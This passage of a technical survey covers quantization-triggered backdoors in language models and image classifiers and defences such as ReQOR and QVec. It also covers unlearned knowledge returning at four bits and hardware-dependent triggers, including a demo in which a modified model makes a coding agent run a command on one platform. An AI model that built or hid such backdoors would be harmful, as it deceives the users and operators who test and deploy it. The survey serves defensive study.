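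| QuantGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | +0.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% | +1.7 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | +3.0 |

Full ReQOR and every other defence in the table cut compliance with harmful requests from 82% to zero under Egashira and colleagues' attack, so ReQOR's main advantage there is quality. Its MMLU gain was about 1.6 points for this attack and averaged 2.97 points across all attacks.

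Most of the gain probably comes from repairing ordinary rounding errors, which ReQOR also does, rather than from removing backdoors. ReQOR raised the average MMLU score of untampered quantized models from 59.3% to 60.7%. A company that doesn't know whether its model is compromised therefore risks little by applying it.

Full ReQOR uses much more memory, though, raising the four models' average size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The 32-bit originals average 9.74 gibibytes, so 16-bit copies would need about 4.87. Anyone with room for the full repair could run the model at 16 bits instead, and the attacks from previous sections that researchers tested at 16 bits stayed dormant. The version with 32 directions is more practical because it adds only about 3% to the quantized model's size.

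In three test cases, each in three formats, restoring only the main direction in every layer removed the planted behaviour completely. Restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences left the behaviour with average success rates of 12% to 85%. Restoring the main direction of the raw weight errors did better but still left an average success rate of 30%. A large weight error may have little effect on the output, because the effect also depends on the inputs it multiplies.

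ReQOR is closely related to methods that repair quantized models purely for quality. Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it makes the same correction as two of them, QERA and EoRA. The source of the sample inputs may matter most. In one test, the exact version of QERA left a success rate of 6.7% with inputs recorded from the full-precision model and 0% with inputs the quantized model had generated. ReQOR's results were the same in both cases.

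### Why outliers defeat most of the repairs

The outlier attack of Zhan and colleagues makes quantization erase the weights that suppress a harmful behaviour. Seo and colleagues tested four defences against it on three models, the largest with 7 billion weights. In the eight cases where the attack worked, its average success rate was 68% without a defence, 59% with noise, 66% with QVec and 69% with QuantGuard. ReQOR lowered the rate to 6.9% with 32 directions and 0.3% with all of them.

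The background example, where an outlier raised the step to 2.0, shows why noise and flipped roundings have so little effect. Noise of 0.001 leaves the weight of 0.31 far below the rounding boundary at 1.0. QVec with α = 0.3 raises the weight to 0.40, which still rounds to zero. Flipping its rounding would make it 2.0, more than six times its original value. No available level is close to 0.31, so the only good remedy is to store a correction separately, as ReQOR does.

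The smaller version of ReQOR was less reliable here. With 32 directions, it left attack success rates of 22% in NF4 and 29% in FP4 on the 7-billion-weight model, while the full repair left at most 1.3%.

### Choosing settings without knowing the attack

Several of these defences require someone to choose a setting, such as the noise level, FlipGuard's share of weights or QVec's α. Seo and colleagues point out that earlier work chose these settings using attack success rates. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a company can't measure the success of an attack it doesn't know about.

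Yang and colleagues assume that a defender using QVec doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's aim. But their procedure for choosing α discards values that reduce accuracy too much, then selects the remaining value with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires examples of the attack.

A defender could instead choose the strongest setting that keeps quality acceptable. For the language models above, this would probably mean a noise level near 0.001, which worked fairly well. It would not have helped with the 4-bit ResNet-18, because no noise level that Yang and colleagues tried was effective.

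A poorly chosen defence can make a backdoor's effects worse. Song and colleagues' attack made an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse 55% of harmless requests. Adding noise of 0.0001 raised the refusal rate to 84%, and using FlipGuard raised it to 74%.

QuantGuard and ReQOR don't need attack results for tuning. QuantGuard requires gradient-based training, for which Seo and colleagues used 1,000 sample texts. ReQOR needs 50 prompts and no training. Neither method is better in every case. In the 8-bit model just described, QuantGuard reduced refusals to 1%, while full ReQOR left them at 31%. On Gemma-2-2B under Song and colleagues' attack, QuantGuard left compliance with harmful requests at 63% in the two 4-bit formats, while full ReQOR reduced it to zero.

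### Detecting an attack by comparing the two versions

The most direct check is to give the full-precision and quantized versions the same prompts and read the answers. In language models, these backdoors often need no secret phrase, so the planted behaviour can show up quickly. Seo and colleagues tested Egashira and colleagues' advertising attack on four models. The average rate was lowest in Llama-3.2-3B, where the attack affected 16% of the quantized model's answers. At that rate, 20 ordinary prompts would produce at least one advertisement 97% of the time.

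This works only if the prompts cover the affected behaviour and someone recognizes it. Ordinary questions won't reveal that a model has started to comply with harmful requests, and insecure code can look fine to a casual reader. Dardini and colleagues note that an attack is more likely to succeed if the misbehaviour looks like a natural limitation of the model. A wrong term in a translation or a polite refusal could easily pass for ordinary damage from quantization.

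Comparing the layers might reveal an attack without anyone guessing what it does. Seo and colleagues compared three attacked models with their untampered originals, using the same-input differences that ReQOR collects. The differences were larger in the attacked models, and more of their total squared size lay along a single direction.

| Model | Size of differences, relative to the original | Share along main direction, original | Share along main direction, attacked |
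|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.21 times | 25% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.17 times | 22% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.15 times | 16% | 32% |

A difference in size of 15% to 21% is of little use without the original model to compare against. The share along the main direction looks more promising. It is at most 25% in every original and at least 32% in every attacked model, so a threshold between those values would sort all six models correctly.

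Six models are far too few to establish a detector, and the comparison is weak because only the attacked models had been through extra training. Harmless extra training might also concentrate the differences, and the detector would then raise false alarms for many of the customized models people share online. A proper test would need models that had received similar training without a backdoor. Seo and colleagues use the measurements only to explain why ReQOR works and don't propose them as a detector.

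Yang and colleagues also found that quantization made the planted answers more likely consistently across prompts in attacked models, but had only small effects in clean models. A defender can measure this difference only if they know which answers the attacker planted.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that predate the defences, and an attacker who knows about a defence can try to get around it. Li and colleagues report that EFRAP withstood such attempts on image classifiers.

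Yang and colleagues tested QVec against an attacker who adds large weights to every layer, which widens the rounding steps and might make a fixed correction less effective. On Gemma-2B, this attacker still made the quantized model mention McDonald's in 89.7% of its answers. QVec reduced that to 0.33%. On image classifiers, QVec cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 8% in one 8-bit case, but only from 50% to 20% at four bits. The attack itself lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier from 90% to 61%.

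In Seo and colleagues' tests, QVec barely affected Zhan and colleagues' outlier-based attack. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that QVec holds up against a reasonably strong attacker. Yang and colleagues used outliers only to interfere with the correction, not to erase weights. Their 8-bit test was also milder than they describe, because they calculate the step for a weight of 10 as 10 / 7, or about 1.43, which is the four-bit figure. With 8-bit levels up to 127, the step would be about 0.08.

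Nobody has yet tested ReQOR against an attacker who designs around it. Seo and colleagues say such an attacker might make the harmful differences weak on ordinary prompts, so that ReQOR would not find their directions. In their tests, ReQOR restored refusals of harmful requests even though its 50 sample prompts contained none, which is somewhat reassuring, but the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Liu and Yan's agents, which misbehave only when they are quantized and the input contains a trigger, would be a harder test, because harmless sample prompts would not include the trigger.

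## Unlearned knowledge that returns at four bits

Quantization can also undo changes developers made in good faith. A developer may want to remove material from a trained model because someone has asked for their data to be erased, because a book is under copyright, or because the material would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the material would cost too much, so developers use unlearning, a short round of further training that is meant to leave the model as if it had never seen the material. In several experiments, models that seemed to have forgotten something at full precision recalled it after 4-bit quantization, although nobody had tampered with them.

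### Why unlearning makes small edits

Most unlearning methods train towards two goals at once:

training objective = forgetting loss + α × retention loss

The forgetting loss makes the unwanted text less likely. Gradient ascent, a common method, runs ordinary training in reverse on that text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes smaller changes once the text has become unlikely. Both methods can ruin a model if used alone, so the retention loss protects the rest of what the model has learned. It either keeps training the model on text it should remember ("practice" in the tables below) or penalizes the model when its predictions on that text drift from the original model's ("matching"). The number α sets the balance between the two losses.

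Unlearning tends to make only small edits to a model, both because developers try to protect its other abilities and because they choose cautious settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024) point out that MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, uses a learning rate one thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, derive a limit on how large the edits can be:

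edit per weight ≤ √(2 × allowed loss / (number of edited weights × sensitivity))

The allowed loss is how much worse the model may become on protected material, and sensitivity is how strongly a change in one weight affects the model's performance on that material. Because of the square root, a developer who wants edits ten times as large can edit only a hundredth as many weights.

For Llama-3.1-8B, they put the limit at about 0.000002 if all 8 billion weights change. This is about 380 times smaller than their estimate of the narrowest gap between NF4 levels, 0.00084. The real limit must be looser, because 4-bit rounding moves most weights by far more than 0.000002 and leaves the model usable. But the edits they measured were still between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap.

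### When an edit survives rounding

In the background example, an edit from 0.31 to 0.33 vanished at four bits and survived at eight. The result also depends on where the weight starts. The same edit would take a weight of 0.34 to 0.36, across the boundary at 0.35, and 4-bit rounding would then enlarge it to 0.1. For a weight at a random position in its rounding interval,

chance that the quantized value changes = edit size / step size

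up to a maximum of 1. With the example's 4-bit step of 0.1, an edit of 0.02 therefore has a one-in-five chance of registering. At eight bits it is larger than the step, so it is certain to register.

Papers on unlearning often give a fixed threshold instead. Zhang and colleagues require an edit larger than a full quantization step, which guarantees that the quantized weight changes. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) requires half a step, which changes the quantized weight from only half of its possible starting positions.

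Mishra and Mehreen also compared the weights of a Llama-2-7B model before and after unlearning. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed. After 4-bit rounding, 99.94% of the weights had the same value in both models. However, this test used one step size for each entire weight matrix, which rounds much more coarsely than common 4-bit formats, which set the step size separately for small blocks of weights. With a step of 0.001, closer to NF4's, about 3% of the weights, or around 200 million, would round to a different value, so the two quantized models would not be identical.

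### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on two models with 7 billion weights, one trained on the Harry Potter novels and the other on BBC news articles. For the novels, they gave the model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text. For the news, they scored the other model's answers to questions about the removed articles. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table includes models trained only on the material to be kept, since unlearning is meant to produce a model like these.

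| Model | Harry Potter text, full precision | Harry Potter text, 4 bits | News questions, full precision | News questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Never trained on the removed text | 14.3 | 13.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, practice | 0.0 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, matching | 13.0 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO, practice | 0.4 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
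| NPO, matching | 12.4 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

At full precision, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with matching reproduced about as little of the novels' wording as a model never trained on them. Rounding to four bits brought most of the text back. At eight bits, all four Harry Potter scores stayed within one point of their full-precision values. On the news models, AWQ and GPTQ at four bits gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

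Quantization restored other abilities too. On questions about news articles that the models were meant to retain, the four unlearned models scored 23 to 39 at full precision and 46 to 49 at four bits. The original model scored 48 at four bits. Since quantization normally makes a model slightly worse, this improvement is good evidence that quantization undid much of the unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods that protect other abilities kept on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits. The 83% appears to be measured against the 4-bit original model, which has itself lost some of the text. For example, they report that 89% of the Harry Potter text came back in the model unlearned by gradient ascent with matching. That model's 4-bit score of 75.6 is 89% of the 4-bit original's 85.3, but 76% of the full-precision original's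 99.8.

### Why other figures are smaller

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give much lower figures for the news articles, 13% at full precision and 54% at four bits. These figures come from the same scores, not a new experiment. Both are the average score for reproducing the articles word for word, divided by the original model's score at full precision. Dividing by the original model's score at four bits would change the 54% to 92%.

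These percentages don't account for what a model can score without having seen the material. The model that never trained on the removed news articles scored 20.8 for reproducing them, which would count as keeping 36% of the original's knowledge. A fairer scale sets that model's score at 0% and the original's at 100%, with both models at four bits. On this scale, the unlearned models were 77% to 96% of the way to the original on the news questions. On the Harry Potter text, three were 73% to 86% of the way, but the one unlearned by gradient ascent with practice was only 6% of the way.

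The effects are smaller or less regular on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten famous people. Sadhu and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The last column of the table below gives the share of the lost score that returned at four bits.

| Test and method | Original | Unlearned, full precision | Unlearned, 4 bits | Share regained |
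|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter text, gradient ascent with matching | 99.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 | 72% |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 76.4 | 27.6 | 49.3 | 44% |
| Famous people, NPO | 76.4 | 36.1 | 42.7 | 16% |
| Hazardous biology, gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity, SimNPO (a simpler NPO), Qwen-3-8B | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 50% |

Sadhu and colleagues write that gradient-based methods regained 6 to 7 percentage points of accuracy. Their tables show a wider range, from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 23.3. The largest rise is doubtful, because another of their tables gives 1.7 points for the same case. They describe a test set of 100 questions, so a gap of a few points may come from only a few answers.

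The kind of test also matters. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so the biology score could fall and recover by only about 50 points, whereas the Harry Potter score could fall almost to zero. Gradient ascent also damaged the Llama model in the biology test so badly that its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 60.3% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing. The two studies used different quantizers, plain rounding in one and NF4 in the other, but plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ gave very similar results, which suggests that the choice of 4-bit method matters less than how the developer did the unlearning.

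### Small edits are only part of the explanation

Edit size alone can't explain when knowledge returns. As the arithmetic for ordinary backdoors showed, rounding erases most small changes but enlarges the rest, so their total can survive. For example, the Harry Potter model learned the novels with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the later unlearning, yet 4-bit rounding preserved its memory of the text and erased most of the unlearning.

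The results of Sadhu and colleagues support the same conclusion. All the existing methods they measured made edits far smaller than the gap between NF4 levels, but the effects often persisted after quantization. SimNPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on the biology questions to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing, and the score was the same after quantization.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that could account for the difference. They argue that unlearning finds a narrow region of weight values in which the model forgets the material, and that rounding pushes it out. For a single weight, the effect of a rounding error is roughly

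change in loss ≈ slope × error + ½ × curvature × error²

so the same error does more harm where the loss curves sharply. On the news model, their plots show a much sharper curve for forgetting than for the abilities to be kept. The plots cover only two random directions among billions, so they illustrate the idea more than they prove it.

Unlearning that protects other abilities would plausibly occupy a narrow region, because its edits have to block some text while their side effects on everything else cancel out. Rounding keeps only a random selection of the edits and greatly enlarges them, which would upset that balance. Breaking a model doesn't require this balance, which may be why the damage from SimNPO survived. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing edits of equal size that do and don't protect other abilities.

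### Repairs and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues' repair, SURE, makes larger edits but only in the parts of the network that react most strongly to the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues try to widen the forgetting region. During training, they round the weights that matter much more for forgetting than for retention, typically 0.1% of the total, so that the model learns to forget despite rounding errors. They also edit only the layers most involved in forgetting. The table compares both repairs on the news articles, with all models at four bits.

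| Model at 4 bits | Reproduces removed text | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never trained on the removed articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with matching | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same, with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same, with a wider region and selected layers | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
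| NPO with practice | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| The same, with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| The same, with a wider region and selected layers | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both repairs bring forgetting close to the level of a model that never saw the articles, but they lower the score in the last column, SURE by 13 to 16 points and the newer method by 7 to 11. SURE is also sensitive to its settings. In one Harry Potter test, the repaired model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from an already low 6.7 to zero. Wang and colleagues' method also reduced recovery under AWQ and GPTQ, though somewhat less than in the main test.

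#### Low-rank adapters

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) make a model unlearn by training only a LoRA adapter. They expect this to allow larger edits without harming the rest of the model. They merge the adapter into the weights before quantization so that rounding affects it too.

Their best result was on Harry Potter, using gradient ascent with matching. At four bits, the model reproduced almost none of the text and answered none of the questions about it correctly. It scored 50.3 on retained material, compared with 51.1 for the quantized original. Answering no questions correctly may be more forgetting than unlearning should aim for. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a 4-bit model that had never been trained on the novels still scored 24 on such questions, probably because the retained fan-site pages cover the same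 stories.

The adapters were much less effective on the news articles. With the same method, the 4-bit model scored 53.7 on questions about the removed articles, against 55.1 for the quantized original, so it had hardly forgotten them. Across the experiments, the adapters' clearest benefit was better performance on retained material, with gains of up to 7.9 points at four bits.

#### Training with quantization in view

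Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty during unlearning whenever the model's raw output scores for unwanted text are too close to the original model's. The required distance is meant to be large enough to remain after the weights are rounded. But it is a fixed number that they chose by experiment, and a difference in outputs doesn't guarantee that any particular weight crosses a rounding boundary.

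The results on the news articles don't support QUAIL. At four bits, the original model scored 36.2 for reproducing the removed text, and the model scored 24.4 after ordinary unlearning. With QUAIL, the scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, depending on the settings. A second test, on misinformation from Twitter, is inconclusive because no version had forgotten anything to begin with. The original scored 16.2, and every unlearned version scored slightly higher.

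#### A minimum edit size

Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and edits about 3.2% of the model's weights there. It then enlarges any edit smaller than the estimated gap between quantization levels, to keep rounding from erasing it. On the biology questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 76.3% to 43.0% at full precision and to 39.0% in NF4, while its MMLU score dropped by only three points.

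The forgetting is incomplete, since 39% is well above guessing. Qwen-3-8B still scored 58.1% in NF4, down from 80.3% for the original model at full precision. The guarantee that an edit survives rounding covers only about 65% of the weights in the chosen layers, because NF4's levels are further apart for larger weights.

It is also unclear how much the minimum edit size contributes. Without it, the Llama model's biology score fell by 0.8 points after quantization, compared with 4.0 points with it. Ordinary rounding damage could explain part of either drop, but the main results include no quantized copy of the original model to check this. Removing the minimum also lowered the MMLU score by ten points, which is surprising because smaller edits should do less harm.

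#### Changing internal representations

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (*KUDA*, 2026) try to disrupt the knowledge inside the network. They identify the layers that store it, then train the model so that the unwanted material produces different internal activations. They also filter out the parts of each edit that would disturb retained knowledge. They report nearly complete removal, with a loss in usefulness of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

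Those figures don't establish that the removal survives quantization. RMU, an earlier method that also changes activations, gives some reason for doubt. When Zhang and colleagues used it on the Harry Potter model, the score for reproducing the text rose from 14.2 at full precision to 50.5 after quantization. KUDA chooses its layers and edits more carefully, so it may do better, but it needs the same test.

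### Suppressed or erased

If a passage comes back after rounding, the unlearned weights must still have contained the information needed to produce it, because plain rounding uses no sample text and can't supply a missing passage of Harry Potter. In these cases, unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge through small differences between weights. A developer who tested the model only at full precision would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

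Results are harder to interpret when the knowledge doesn't return. Gradient ascent without protection left both 7-billion-weight models scoring zero on the unlearned material at every precision, but they also scored zero on the material they were supposed to keep. Eight-bit rounding usually brings back little because it preserves the edits that suppress the knowledge, so passing a test at eight bits doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

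Some models that remained useful did not regain the unlearned text at four bits. Abitante and colleagues found that ordinary gradient ascent with matching, without an adapter, reduced the score for the Harry Potter text to zero at full precision, and it stayed at zero at four bits. The model still scored 44 on retained material. Zhang and colleagues had seen the text return under a method of the same name. Different training settings probably explain the discrepancy, but neither group's results show which settings matter.

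Quantization can also fail to bring out knowledge that a model has kept. Sadhu and colleagues tested LUNAR, a method that redirects a model's internal signals so that the model acts as if it can't answer. LUNAR changes one table of weights outside the layers they had linked to the unwanted answers, and by their measure, those layers' contribution changed by close to zero. LUNAR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 76.3% to 62.1%, and quantization raised it only to 63.8%.

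## Identical weights that behave differently on different hardware

Two computers can load the same model weights, in the same number format, and calculate slightly different results from the same input because their processors do the arithmetic differently. These differences are usually too small to matter, but in 2026 researchers built image classifiers and language models in which the differences determine whether the model misbehaves.

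### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), a property called associativity. Floating-point addition is not associative because the computer rounds after each step. For example, the next bfloat16 value above 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.003 to 1, the result of 1.003 rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.006, the total of 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

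Graphics processors (GPUs) constantly compute long sums, splitting each one into groups, adding the groups in parallel and combining the totals. The software chooses a grouping that suits the processor, so two processors can get different totals from the same numbers.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 100 by 100 table in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of the 10,000 entries should add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 gets 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gets 0.99999905, a difference of less than one part in a million. FP32 can't store 0.01 exactly, and the A100's result is the closest FP32 number to the correct sum for the value stored instead.

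### Balancing an image on the decision boundary

An image classifier scores each category and chooses the one with the highest score. If a photograph scores 5.2 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog", a deviation of 0.000002 doesn't change the answer. But suppose an attacker has altered the model so that the same photograph scores 5.200001 for "cat" and 5.200000 for "dog". The photograph is now almost on the decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal, and the same deviation can reverse the answer.

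Möller and colleagues use this principle in two steps. They first move the boundary very close to one chosen image while changing the rest of the model as little as possible. They then make tiny changes until the model classifies the image differently on two processors. In one of their models, the first step alone was enough in 56% of attempts, and both steps together worked in 96%.

Such an attack could affect a company that develops a model on one kind of GPU and runs it for customers on another. If a customer reported the misclassified image, the company's developers would see the correct answer on their own machines.

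The group tested three image models, ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer (ViT), in FP32, FP16 and bfloat16. They used five Nvidia setups: an H100, an A100, an A100 partitioned by virtualization software, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts, each with a new random image. The table shows the average success rates for the different setups. The last column covers a harder version of the attack, in which only one setup may get the image wrong.

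| Model | Pairs, FP32 | Pairs, FP16 and bfloat16 | One setup against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94% to 98% | 99.75% to 100% | 64% to 93% |
| ResNet-18, without the two A100 setups as a pair | 100% | 100% | 90% to 99% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100% | 100% | 94% to 99% |

The table leaves out the pairing of ordinary and partitioned A100s because they gave bit-identical results with ResNet-18, so the attack had no difference to exploit. In the 16-bit formats, though, the published averages imply that two or three of the 100 attempts on this pair succeeded, so the results can't have been identical every time.

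Möller and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every other pair. That figure can't be quite right for ViT in FP32, where three setups averaged 94% with a spread of six points, so some pairs must have been lower. The attack was still very reliable, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

The attack became less reliable when the group targeted several images at once. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective on larger sets. Each image needs its own shift in the boundary, and the shifts can conflict with one another or damage the model.

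An attacker doesn't have to alter the part of the model where the GPUs' results differ. When the group changed only ViT's first layer, which some pairs of GPUs compute identically, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Once the image is close enough to the decision boundary, small differences in other layers can change the model's answer.

### Defences for image classifiers

Möller and colleagues tried four defences. The first adds noise to the input image. The backdoors kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point values, but quickly stopped working above that level. In FP32, that much noise changes a value near 1 by about 0.0001, while one brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255 of the full range, or about 0.004. Changing an image by a single brightness level would therefore probably disable most of the backdoors.

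The second defence varies how many images the GPU processes together, which can change the order of additions. Depending on the model and hardware, the attack's success rate stayed near 100%, fell to around 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero. A company couldn't rely on this defence without knowing how well it works on the company's own model and hardware.

The other two defences change the number format or the weights. The table shows how many of the backdoors still worked.

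| Defence | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an FP32 model partly in 16-bit arithmetic | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Three steps of further training | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Further training worked best because even a tiny change to the weights usually moves the boundary away from the chosen image. Möller and colleagues recommend this kind of active change to the model.

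### Triggers that work on any prompt

A backdoor limited to a few chosen inputs is less useful against a language model, whose users write their own prompts. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *FloatDoor*. They trained a model to enlarge the small differences between computing platforms into a clear internal signal, then trained its later layers to respond to that signal.

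In the first test, the small model Qwen3-4B began each reply with an invisible character meant to identify the platform it was running on. The platforms included several Nvidia GPUs, a Google TPU, and processors from Amazon and Alibaba. Across five combinations of two or three platforms, the model produced the right character 92% to 99% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training.

The second test used the larger Qwen3-8B and a set of difficult programming tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on the target GPU, an A100, and in 15.7% on an H200. A version with the internal signal but no training to respond to it did so in 11.8% of cases. The attack lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by only about one point, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed it.

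Loose and colleagues could disable the invisible character by running the model in FP32 or by deleting the smallest 10% of its weights. Both platforms had produced the right character on 100% of prompts, but after either change they did so on less than 1%, while benchmark scores moved by less than a point. They didn't report the same test for the vulnerable code, and they note that an attacker who planned for these defences might get around them. FP32 also slows the model down and doesn't protect against every attack, since the one by Möller and colleagues works on models built for that format.

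### Weight2Shell and numbers close to zero

In November 2026, the security firm CertiK demonstrated a trigger that doesn't depend on the order of addition. Its researchers connected a modified Qwen model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed "hello Mr Andersen" (*Weight2Shell*, 2026). The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on an Apple Mac, but only returned the greeting when the model ran on an A100. The agent had permission to run commands in both cases.

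The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file changes. The model also contained no instruction to check which device it was running on. But the matching hashes showed only that both machines had the same file. The firm had altered the weights beforehand, and comparing the file's hash with that of the original developer's file would have revealed the change.

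The trigger uses subnormals, the numbers closest to zero that a floating-point format can hold. The smallest ordinary positive number in bfloat16 is 2^−126. Below that, the format drops the usual leading 1 and uses its seven fraction bits to count multiples of 2^−133, which gives 127 evenly spaced values between zero and 2^−126. Some hardware and software treat subnormals as zero, often because handling them properly takes longer.

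CertiK tested this with 4,096 numbers, each either 2^−130 or −2^−130. Doubling them should give 2^−129 or −2^−129, which bfloat16 can store exactly as 16 or −16 units of 2^−133. On the Mac, an M5 Max running PyTorch's software for Apple GPUs, all 4,096 products were zero. On the A100, all 4,096 were correct, including their signs. CertiK notes that this test alone can't show which step turned the Mac's values into zero.

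The products are only about 10^−39, but the difference between keeping them and turning them into zero can affect the model's answer. Once a value becomes zero, it stays zero whatever the model multiplies it by, while a tiny nonzero value can still influence later calculations. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that the attack uses this difference in the model's gates, which control how much individual neurons contribute. On the Mac, the gate value becomes zero, whereas on the A100 it remains nonzero and the neuron stays active.

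Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports that the firm ran the Calculator test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a separate test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The separate test used 20 requests that the original model refused on both machines. The modified model behaved as before on the Mac, but on the A100 none of its 20 answers contained a standard refusal phrase. On 18 further requests, the firm found signs of refusal in 17 answers on the Mac and in none on the A100.

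The unwanted behaviour appeared on the Mac in one test and on the A100 in the other, so neither machine is safer in general. In both tests, the difference between the machines remained when the firm switched to MLX-LM and vLLM, two other common programs for running models.

Antipov notes that the automatic refusal check looked only for refusal phrases, so an answer without one may still not have given the user what they asked for. The damage from a tool call also depends on what the agent has permission to do. This is a security firm's own demonstration, and the reported tests cover 38 requests and one greeting. They show that the attack is possible, but give little evidence of how reliably it would work on other prompts or machines.

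### Requests that affect one another

Even on a single machine, the answer to one person's request can depend on what other people are asking. This can happen when a server quantizes activations as well as weights. In dynamic quantization, the server chooses the step size while the model runs, based on the activations at that moment. Servers also save time by processing requests from several users together, in a batch. If the whole batch shares one scale, an 8-bit version of the rule is

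step size = (largest activation in the batch − smallest activation in the batch) / 255

Suppose one user's activations range from 0 to 2.55. The quantization step is 0.01, and an activation of 0.314 rounds to 0.31. If another user's request adds an activation of 25.5 to the batch, the step rises to 0.1 and the first user's 0.314 rounds to 0.3. This slightly changes the first user's calculation, so their output carries some information about the second request.

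In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind searched for this problem in public models. They built a program that traces which users' inputs can affect which outputs, and ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, all in ONNX, a format widely used for moving models between programs.

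The program found leaks between requests in 269 files and proved that 361 had none. It reached no conclusion about the other 1,050, because it can only analyse files that meet certain conditions, for example that data sizes are fixed and the program covers every operation used. The leaks in all 269 files came from one standard operation, which computes a shared scale for the whole batch. Nobody had planted them, and Küchler and colleagues thought they might be difficult to exploit.

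*Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later showed that an attacker could exploit this kind of leak, at least in the laboratory. The attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's, and the attacker sees the probability of the most likely next token in their own output. The attacker then tries possible tokens for the victim's text until one produces the same probability. The attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in tests on three small language models, the largest with 135 million weights.

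Those figures count only the runs that finished within four hours. Nearly all did when the text resembled the model's training data, but only 12 of 100 runs finished when a model trained on children's stories was tested on Wikipedia text. Each batch also held only two requests, and the match had to be accurate to about a millionth. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, with settings that should have given identical results, the probabilities still varied, and such noise could hide the leak.

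The leak disappears if the server computes a separate scale for each token. Most programs for serving language models already do this in their 8-bit integer modes. The group found that an 8-bit floating-point mode of vLLM and general-purpose tools from ONNX Runtime and PyTorch use a shared scale by default.

### How hardware triggers compare with quantization

Quantization changes a model's numbers far more than a change of hardware does. In the background example, 4-bit rounding turned 0.31 into 0.3, a change of about 3%, while the sums on the A100 and H100 differed by less than 0.0001%. An attacker who relies on hardware therefore has to change the model's behaviour with much smaller differences than those quantization introduces in nearly every weight.

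| Trigger | Size of the difference | Inputs affected in the tests | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
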